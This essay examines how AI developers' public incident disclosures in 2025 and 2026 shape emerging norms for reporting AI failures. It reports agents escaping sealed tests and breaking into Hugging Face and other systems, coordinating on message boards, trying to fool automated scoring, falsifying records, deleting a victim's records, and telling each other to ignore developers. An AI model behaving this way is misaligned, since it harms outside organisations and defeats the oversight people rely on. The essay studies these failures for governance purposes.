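# How early incident disclosures shape later norms for reporting AI failures

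## What does it mean to disclose an AI failure, and what does a reporting norm settle?

Incident reporting means recording events in which a technology did harm, or nearly did, and passing the record to people who can act on it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had such systems, but in AI the practice is young and mostly voluntary. During the summer and autumn of 2026, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, told the public that their models had taken harmful actions nobody had asked for. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events, so the companies largely decided for themselves what to disclose, when and to whom.

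Decisions about how to disclose an AI failure can outlast the incident itself. If later developers and legislators use the 2026 disclosures as a model, those disclosures will have settled much of how AI failures are made public. But they may have settled very little, even if later reports resemble them, because companies can produce similar reports without influencing each other.

### The terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or crosses a limit its operator set. In 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them. The episode still counts as an incident because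 the model acted outside the test environment its operator meant it to stay in.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an upcoming ChatGPT update was slightly off, as the company recounted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. If the company had listened to the testers, this would have been a near miss, and probably nobody outside OpenAI would have heard of it.

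Definitions of an AI incident vary in whether they include near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as a kind of incident, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also places them within incident reporting. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that regulators tend to keep their definitions closer to harm that has actually happened.

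A public disclosure is an account of an incident that anyone can read, such as OpenAI's short first post about the ChatGPT update. A notification goes to a regulator or an affected party and may stay confidential. When Anthropic uncovered an espionage campaign in September 2025, it told affected organisations and the authorities weeks before it told the public. A post-mortem is a written analysis of a failure, its causes and the planned fixes. OpenAI's second, much longer post about the same update qualifies as a post-mortem, but the first hardly does.

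### Six choices

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A reporting norm is a shared expectation of this sort about failures, whether or not a law stands behind it. It settles six things:

- The threshold is the severity or type of event at which the expectation to report begins. A threshold of serious harm loses most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents did major harm and 82% did none. A very low threshold buries the recipient in reports.
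- The scope is the part of a model's life that counts: only products in customers' hands, or training and internal testing as well. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favours regular reports on models that companies use in-house, because the risk from those models does not wait for a product launch.
- The clock is the time allowed and the moment from which it runs. A company can count from detection, from confirmation or from the end of its own investigation, and these may lie weeks apart. For severe incidents Wei and Heim suggest an early notice that the company amends as it learns more.
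- The recipient may be a regulator, the people affected, other developers or the public. Each wider circle brings more risk of leaking security details or trade secrets, and more embarrassment.
- The content runs from a bare notice to a full causal analysis. Sidhu and colleagues compared official templates and found that the European Commission's asks at first for little more than what went wrong and the likely cause. The template of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks reporters from the start to separate direct causes from contributing factors.
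- The investigator is whoever establishes the facts: the developer, an outside group that the developer invites in, or a body with powers of its own.

These choices affect one another and depend largely on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that a single system rarely achieves both learning and accountability. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer the details others could learn from. So if a norm names a regulator as the recipient, reports may contain less detail unless the norm also offers a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report from some penalties.

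### What developers published before July 2026

OpenAI released a ChatGPT update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the older version on Monday. It then published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributing the behaviour to too much weight on short-term user feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" and found it more notable that it existed at all, given that journalists were already pursuing the story.

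On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, explaining that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had let good results from its other tests and a small user trial outweigh its testers' unease, which it now called the wrong decision. It promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to announce even subtle updates. Willison compared this second account to a good post-mortem of the kind software companies write after an outage.

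xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a rougher year. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and then posted a statement. Someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions at about 3:15 that morning, it said, and xAI would now publish those instructions, tighten its review of changes and staff a monitoring team around the clock. The statement did not name the person, give the altered text or explain how the change had got past review, gaps that VentureBeat noted in *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

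In July Grok produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and this time xAI disclosed more detail. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation, which included the hour a faulty update went in, the 16 hours it stayed live, and the three lines of instructions that xAI held responsible. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, had already pointed to a different line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. She could read it because xAI was publishing the instructions. xAI did not include that line among the three it blamed. Of everything xAI promised in May, publishing the instructions did the most to let anyone check its later account.

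Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes misuse by outsiders. A group that the company judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against roughly thirty organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts and notifying those affected, and went public about two months after detection. Its own Threat Intelligence team investigated, making heavy use of Claude, the model the attackers had used. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its web page, which had overstated the attack's speed, and dated the correction.

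| Choice | OpenAI, ChatGPT update | xAI, Grok | Anthropic, espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None stated; users and press had noticed | None stated; users and press had noticed | None stated; the company stressed that the case was a first |
| Scope | Released product | Released product | Released product, misused by outsiders |
| Clock | Short post within about three days of recognising the problem, full account in five | Under two days in May, about three in July | Private notices during the ten-day investigation, publication after two months |
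| Recipient | Public | Public, on X | Affected organisations and authorities, then the public |
| Content | Dates, causes, overlooked warnings, fixes | In May a time and fixes; in July also the lines blamed | Course of the attack, targets by sector, response |
| Investigator | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic |

OpenAI and xAI were explaining behaviour that their users were already posting about, so silence would have hidden only the cause. Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent, so its report is the better precedent for strictly voluntary disclosure. None of the three accounts dealt with an event in training or internal testing, and no outside body investigated any of them. A developer looking for guidance in early 2026 would have found examples of what to include in a report but almost nothing on when one was due.

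### How one disclosure could shape the next

A company facing its first serious incident has little to guide it and may look at what others did. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations in an emerging field grow alike, partly because they imitate each other under uncertainty. Haunschild and Miner (1997) tested the idea in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* by studying which investment banks companies chose to advise them on 539 acquisitions. Uncertainty made companies more inclined to copy common choices and, to some extent, to copy firms with particular traits. It did not make them more inclined to copy choices that had turned out well, which they did only when the outcomes were highly salient.

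If AI companies behave in the same way, a very early disclosure is at a disadvantage, since one or two reports do not make a common practice. It would have to spread because a prominent company made it or because it had a conspicuous result, such as public praise or a lawsuit. Later, a format can spread because it is common, whether or not it helps anyone learn from failures.

Advocates can also spread a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink, who studied norms among countries, described "norm entrepreneurs", people who use a particular case to argue for a general standard. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. The protection of medical personnel in war goes back to his efforts. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, advocates first persuade others, the norm reaches a tipping point, many more adopt it by imitation, and eventually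 nobody debates it. Many norms never reach the tipping point. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its first twenty countries, then spread to about forty-eight more in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at no less than about a third of countries, but that threshold means little in an industry where a third of the frontier developers might be two companies. Their other condition, that the norm needs the support of critical actors without whom it would fail in its purpose, applies better to AI.

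Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, is advocacy of this type. It uses the Hugging Face intrusion to argue for general rules, including mandatory reporting of near misses, coverage of training and internal use, and independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases.

Legislators also copy one another's texts. Sidhu and colleagues record that New York's RAISE Act began with its own thresholds for a reportable event and ended up with California's definition. California had enacted that definition in 2025, so the disclosures of summer 2026 played no part in this copying. A disclosure can shape other laws this way only if it first influences the statute they copy.

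### Telling influence from coincidence

Companies can publish similar reports without copying each other. After a much-publicised intrusion, every developer checks its own logs and gets questions from the same reporters. The same lawyers or security consultants may also advise several companies at once, and DiMaggio and Powell treat the professions as a source of similarity separate from imitation and political pressure. Willison's comparison with outage post-mortems also suggests that two AI companies that both publish a timeline, a cause and a list of fixes may be following a software engineering habit older than either company.

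Timing is the easiest sign of influence to check, but also the weakest. A report influenced by an earlier one must come after it, but two reports prompted by the same outside event can also appear in that order. Timing is stronger evidence when a company has known about an incident for months and publishes only after a rival does. A short gap can be misleading. According to Hoefer, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and within days three federal agencies had published voluntary practices for handling them. Joint guidance usually takes longer than that to write, so the agencies had probably started some of it before the disclosure.

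Copied wording or format is better evidence of influence, especially when the shared detail is unusual. Every incident report includes dates, so finding them in two reports shows little, but a four-part legal definition that reappears in another state's statute is much harder to explain by chance.

The reasons people give for their actions are also evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that norms prompt justifications even from those who break them. The United States felt obliged to explain why it still used land mines in South Korea, which it would not have done without an emerging norm against them. By the same logic, if a developer declines to publish and then makes excuses, those excuses are evidence that a norm exists. Stated reasons are not fully reliable, since a company may cite a rival's example to look good, or omit it on legal advice.

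The 2025 cases show how signs of influence can conflict. xAI's May statement came two weeks after OpenAI's post-mortem, which is consistent with influence. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly said he expected a full and transparent explanation from xAI. The remark may have been a jab at a competitor, but it works as one only if people already think an explanation is owed. But xAI's statement cites no precedent, and The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier Grok incident in February, more than two months before OpenAI published anything about sycophancy.

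## What did OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose in summer 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody outside OpenAI could have watched this test, whereas users had seen ChatGPT's sycophancy and Grok's outbursts for themselves. The public heard about the break-in because Hugging Face noticed it and published first.

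### From an unknown attacker to a full report

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it had cut the intruder off. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that it did not know which model the agent used. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, was still checking whether these included customers' data, and had told law enforcement.

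OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged odd activity on the company's internal systems, which at first looked like a separate matter. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own intruder, which showed OpenAI that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail.

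On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged its role. The headline of its post (OpenAI, 2026) described two companies partnering to address a security incident, but the second sentence made clear that OpenAI's models were responsible. The company named one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, described a second only as more capable and unreleased, and promised more details after its investigation. It also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the post did not explain how much OpenAI had relied on Hugging Face to connect the activity to the breach there. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI also had not said what data its agents reached or how long they had access before anyone noticed.

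Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that by 24 July OpenAI faced growing calls for a fuller account. A few days later, Hugging Face published its own account, a technical timeline that reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier (2026) reproduced the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test the agents were taking.

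OpenAI published an update of seven bullet points that week. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared it unfavourably with Hugging Face's 23-page report. The update contained new information, including that the agents had used other people's accounts on four outside services, but did not give the date when OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

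Two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, disclosed many of the remaining details on 5 August in a late addition to the programme of Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to Fortune (2026), they traced the behaviour back to early May, more than two months before the intrusion. They also disclosed that the agents had broken into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Axios reported under the headline *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *What Happened* that he found the talk very helpful. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and the evaluation group METR published an outside investigation.

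| Date in 2026 | Event | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 26 August, after about 92 days |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a test run; on-call staff let it continue | 26 August, after 60 days |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | 5 August, after 31 days |
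| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems | 16 July, 5 days after the start |
| 19 July | An alert goes off at OpenAI; agents gain administrator control of one of its research clusters | 5 August, after 17 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion | 21 July, after 1 day |

What Hugging Face already knew became public within days, while facts that only OpenAI held took between two weeks and three months to come out. Some of that delay was innocent, since OpenAI had to search an enormous volume of logs and the early signs may have made sense only in hindsight. But how long a company appears to have taken also depends heavily on when the reporting clock starts. OpenAI admitted its role one day after attribution, two days after the July alert, ten days after the intrusion began, 24 days after the alert of 27 June and eight weeks after the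 signals in late May. The May and June signals concerned misbehaviour inside OpenAI, not an attack on Hugging Face, so a rule could start the clock from them only if it made internal misbehaviour reportable.

Both companies revised their accounts. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its July post. Forlini noticed that Hugging Face had quietly changed its text to clarify that Modal, a cloud company, had not itself been breached, though the agents had also compromised one of its customers. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such revisions are not a failure of public reporting as long as companies date them, because dated corrections preserve a record of what the companies knew at each stage. Anthropic had also issued a dated correction to its espionage report in 2025.

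### The technical report

OpenAI's report is just under forty pages long. It describes the test environment, the agents' behaviour before the incident, the intrusion, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. It then draws separate lessons for security and for alignment, which is the effort to make models do what their developers intend. It ends with a plan of action and a table of key events.

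The most damaging part of OpenAI's account covers the months before the intrusion. OpenAI writes that an internal team saw an agent breaking its limits in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

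Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. OpenAI did not dispute them, but its assessment differed slightly between the two documents it published that day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it used "should" instead of "could", which comes closer to admitting fault.

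The table of key events also omits two warnings that the text describes, the late-May observation and the 27 June alert, although it times the agents' actions to the minute from 20 April onwards. Someone reading only the table would think that OpenAI had its first warning on 5 July. The text does not explain why nothing came of the warnings. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board, but it did not say whether the team that had seen the board in May told anyone. The company is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents and limited this report to technical lessons.

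OpenAI was more open about the models' behaviour. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents also had a lot of time to keep trying. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around a missing or broken tool in unintended ways, and that this habit grew during one of the training runs behind the main model. An ordinary breach report would have covered only the security failures. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarises the conclusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

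OpenAI's May 2025 post-mortem on sycophancy had much the same contents, including an admission that the company had overlooked warnings. If OpenAI's 2026 report followed a precedent, it was most likely this post-mortem.

OpenAI's plan of action has four parts: tighter security around research systems, more monitoring, more alignment training and better incident response. Some of these commitments are more specific than many AI safety commitments from the last two years. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, if responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

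All of these deadlines are internal. The plan's only provision for telling outsiders is that someone will have authority over notifying affected parties "where appropriate". OpenAI set no threshold or deadline for publishing accounts of future incidents, though it promised in the companion post to keep sharing what it learns. Other developers can learn no more from OpenAI's disclosure about when a report is due than they could from the 2025 examples.

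| Choice | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None stated; an intruder had reached its live systems | None stated; its models had attacked a company that had already gone public |
| Scope | Its own live systems | Training and internal testing, including a model it never meant to release |
| Clock | First notice three days after cutting off the intruder, technical timeline about two weeks after | Acknowledgement one day after attribution, full report 36 days later |
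| Recipient | Law enforcement and the public; a promise to contact affected parties | Hugging Face, other affected services and the maker of the flawed software; the public |
| Content | Damage, course of the attack, evidence from its logs | Earlier warnings, course of the attack, causes in training, fixes |
| Investigator | Hugging Face with outside forensic specialists | OpenAI, with the security firm CrowdStrike checking key findings; METR and Redwood Research on the agents' behaviour |

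The summer 2026 disclosures differed from those of 2025 mainly in what they covered and who investigated. OpenAI described events during training and the conduct of a model that no customer had used, and it let outsiders look at part of the evidence.

Critics wanted more from OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' messages that the Black Hat speakers had shown. It also omitted OpenAI's instructions to the agents. Other publications from the same day partly filled these gaps. The companion post prints several messages, and METR described the instructions in general terms. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that security advisers still wanted to know what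 standards and controls the whole industry should adopt, which is probably too much to ask of one company's post-mortem.

### What METR could examine

According to The Decoder, METR proposed in late July that AI companies keep systematic logs of incidents in which agents defy their developers' intentions, and that they open the worst incidents to deeper investigation. On 29 July, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

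The investigators were originally due to spend two days with OpenAI, but it invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. The set of agent transcripts grew from about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, to about 1,300. The transcripts included the models' written reasoning. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from accessing.

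METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the first detailed account of the attack's scale. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described this as much larger than people had believed. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway to help the group.

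The investigators also changed the accepted explanation of the motive. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both described the intrusion in July as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers early on and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. OpenAI's technical report still describes an attempt to steal solutions, while its companion post is closer to METR's account. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because securing the answers would do little to stop agents that can already produce them.

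METR's findings also have limits. About 7% of the transcripts contain records that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments, and the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. There were over a thousand transcripts, often millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), which was too much for three people to read. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. Anthropic had likewise used Claude to investigate the misuse of Claude in 2025.

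The agreement set seven questions for the investigators: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators looked almost entirely at the final week. This left out the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July and the origins of the behaviour in training. The agreement also did not cover safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the company's plan of action.

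METR's questions were all about the agents, not the staff who were supposed to stop them, so its review did not examine the alert of 27 June or the response of 5 July, even though both fall within the period it covered. For OpenAI's own conduct, readers depend on OpenAI and on some press reporting from unnamed sources. They also have to rely on OpenAI for its claim that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, because METR did not see the technical report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

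OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a high-level description of the scope and terms. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators wrote in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting. They stood by their conclusions, and I see no sign that they were wrong to do so.

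METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, which is fair in terms of access. But an investigator that depends on future invitations has a reason to be lenient, and METR deserves credit for admitting this.

### How voluntary was it?

By 20 July OpenAI had little choice about admitting its role. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to Reuters reporting carried by Calcalist. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, according to OpenAI's technical report, so it would probably have identified the attacker soon. OpenAI still controlled the wording and, to some extent, the timing of its disclosure. It published within a day rather than waiting for Hugging Face or a reporter to name it.

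The later disclosures were more voluntary. Outsiders had no obvious way of learning that staff had let a run continue on 27 June, or that OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the behaviour. OpenAI had promised on 21 July to publish a fuller account, before the public calls for one that Forlini reported. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company only in the week the report came out, too late to have prompted it. However, other state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and a company has less to lose by publishing first if it expects investigators to read its files.

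Legal duties explain little of what the public got to read. Besides the gap in federal law, California later found that the incident fell below its reporting threshold, and OpenAI's notice to EU authorities was separate from publication. If anything, the law gave OpenAI some reason to keep quiet, because any detail in the report could help someone trying to prosecute it. Schneier asked why nobody was doing so under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, made a prosecution less likely when he said on 21 July that he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

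OpenAI's response to the incident of 5 July is the best indication of what it would have done if there had been no victim. Its responders knew that day that agents had taken control of an internal service. That makes the event an AI incident, even though they knew of no harm to outsiders. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The public heard about the incident a month later, in a talk about the attack on Hugging Face.

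## How did other developers respond to the first disclosure?

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI before OpenAI's admission. Anthropic had reached two of its three victims, and neither had noticed anything, so Anthropic could have kept quiet at much less risk than OpenAI.

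More disclosures followed into October, some from the two companies and some from outside researchers who had found traces of AI agents on public websites. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes other AI companies as having "jumped on the bandwagon". That is partly right, because Anthropic has said that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own search. But five of the incidents came from tests that a single supplier had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet, and a shared fault like that can produce a cluster of similar reports even if the companies ignore each other.

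### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began its review on 23 July in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. It searched 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude, like OpenAI's agents, had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The company stopped all such tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified the three organisations involved and Irregular, which had built the tests.

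In every case, Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude published harmful software in a public library used by programmers, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In a third test, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months.

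Anthropic's account was much fuller than OpenAI's post of 21 July. It gave the dates of detection and notification, described each incident and listed precautions that Anthropic and Irregular could have taken. Anthropic promised to release one transcript within a week and said it was discussing an outside review with METR. It also encouraged other AI developers to search their own records.

Anthropic ended by listing ways its case differed from OpenAI's. It said that it had found the incidents itself, that its models had used an open connection whereas OpenAI's had broken out of a sealed environment, and that its most recent model had stopped after identifying the target as real. It also judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test). A company that discloses after a rival can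 present its case as the milder one. Within six weeks, Anthropic had withdrawn or weakened two of these four points.

### One supplier, two developers

OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more sets of incidents on 4 August that outside testers had found. Irregular had told OpenAI on 29 July that models had reached the internet during tests meant to be isolated. Again, a fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the site and used credentials it found there. OpenAI added that Irregular had communicated about related incidents involving "other labs" in the same testing environment.

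Anthropic notified Irregular only two days before Irregular notified OpenAI. Neither developer says the first notice led to the second, but it probably did, since Irregular was investigating alongside Anthropic that week. If so, OpenAI's admission of 21 July led to a further disclosure by OpenAI two weeks later, through its competitor Anthropic and their shared supplier Irregular. This influence would be more direct than setting an example, because Irregular gave OpenAI a fact it needed to know.

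The other incidents on OpenAI's list came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 25 July, AISI began a set of tests with internet access deliberately switched on. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. It counted 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the exercise. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic has since acknowledged that AISI's report concerned Claude Mythos 5.

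AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detection, and both published the next day. An alarm had alerted AISI to these events, so it would probably have found them even if the Hugging Face incident had never been disclosed. That disclosure may still have affected how quickly AISI went public.

OpenAI said it would review how it works with outside testers, including how they notify it of incidents. Anthropic had already changed its terms by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the tests, check beforehand that the tasks are solvable, state what the model may interact with and monitor each run live. The practices it listed do not include a deadline for reporting incidents to Anthropic or anyone harmed.

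The same post contains a rare mention of less serious events. Anthropic wrote that its models had used various configuration mistakes in its internal test environments, without compromising any outside system. It did not say how many there were or describe any of them. Under a norm that covered near misses, these events would have had their own report.

### Anthropic revises its explanation

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test environment. On 31 August it also reported that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it published a long alignment assessment that went further and disclosed a fourth break-in.

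The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to decide which transcripts to check, partly for speed, and the agent had missed some. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, so the outside review had produced a result before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

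The company also tested its July explanation. Its researchers restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw, to see if they would behave differently. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic had largely taken this at face value. But when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm and still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

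The research model that had stopped its attack on its own usually continued when restarted from the same transcript, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck. The September report also states that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, a detail missing from the July account.

Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, and that it had wanted to disclose quickly. The early notices that Wei and Heim recommend involve this trade-off, and Anthropic's two reports fit that recommendation well. The drawback is that a milder explanation circulated for six weeks, when interest in the case was probably highest.

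Commentators still disagreed about the cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that this was a problem in the supply chain for tests, since one partner had built all four. The shared fault explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why it kept attacking after seeing evidence that they were real. Anthropic attributed that partly to its own training. For the final version of Mythos 5, it had dropped some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, because employees found the model more usable without them. It now called this a mistake. This was one of the more valuable admissions of the summer, because an outsider could hardly have discovered the decision.

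Anthropic announced an agreement with METR in the same report. METR would get eight weeks, which could be extended, along with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with employees who were free to share confidential information. OpenAI had given METR's team six days in its offices and a fixed range of dates.

### A German wiki and OpenAI's deadlines

OpenAI's next disclosure was involuntary. On 4 September Reuters published a report by Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki for programmers, which the agents had been using as a message board since May. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had previously had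 about 20 edits in a decade. Its moderator knew something was wrong long before the public did, and had started deleting the agents' pages in June.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Others said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged any investigation, and said the wiki would not have belonged in a report about Hugging Face because the two were unrelated.

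The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face episode as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures, but had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, for which it saw no clear reporting standard. The company said it was "past time" to define one. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that excuses are evidence of a norm, and OpenAI's excuse was the lack of a clear standard rather than a claim that its agents' behaviour was a private matter.

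On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes and invented missing data during training, left themselves instructions to ignore developers' messages, and uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In another case, models passed each other answers through an internal software store. Several of these cases had no outside victim, so OpenAI had set its threshold for reporting far below the severity of the Hugging Face intrusion.

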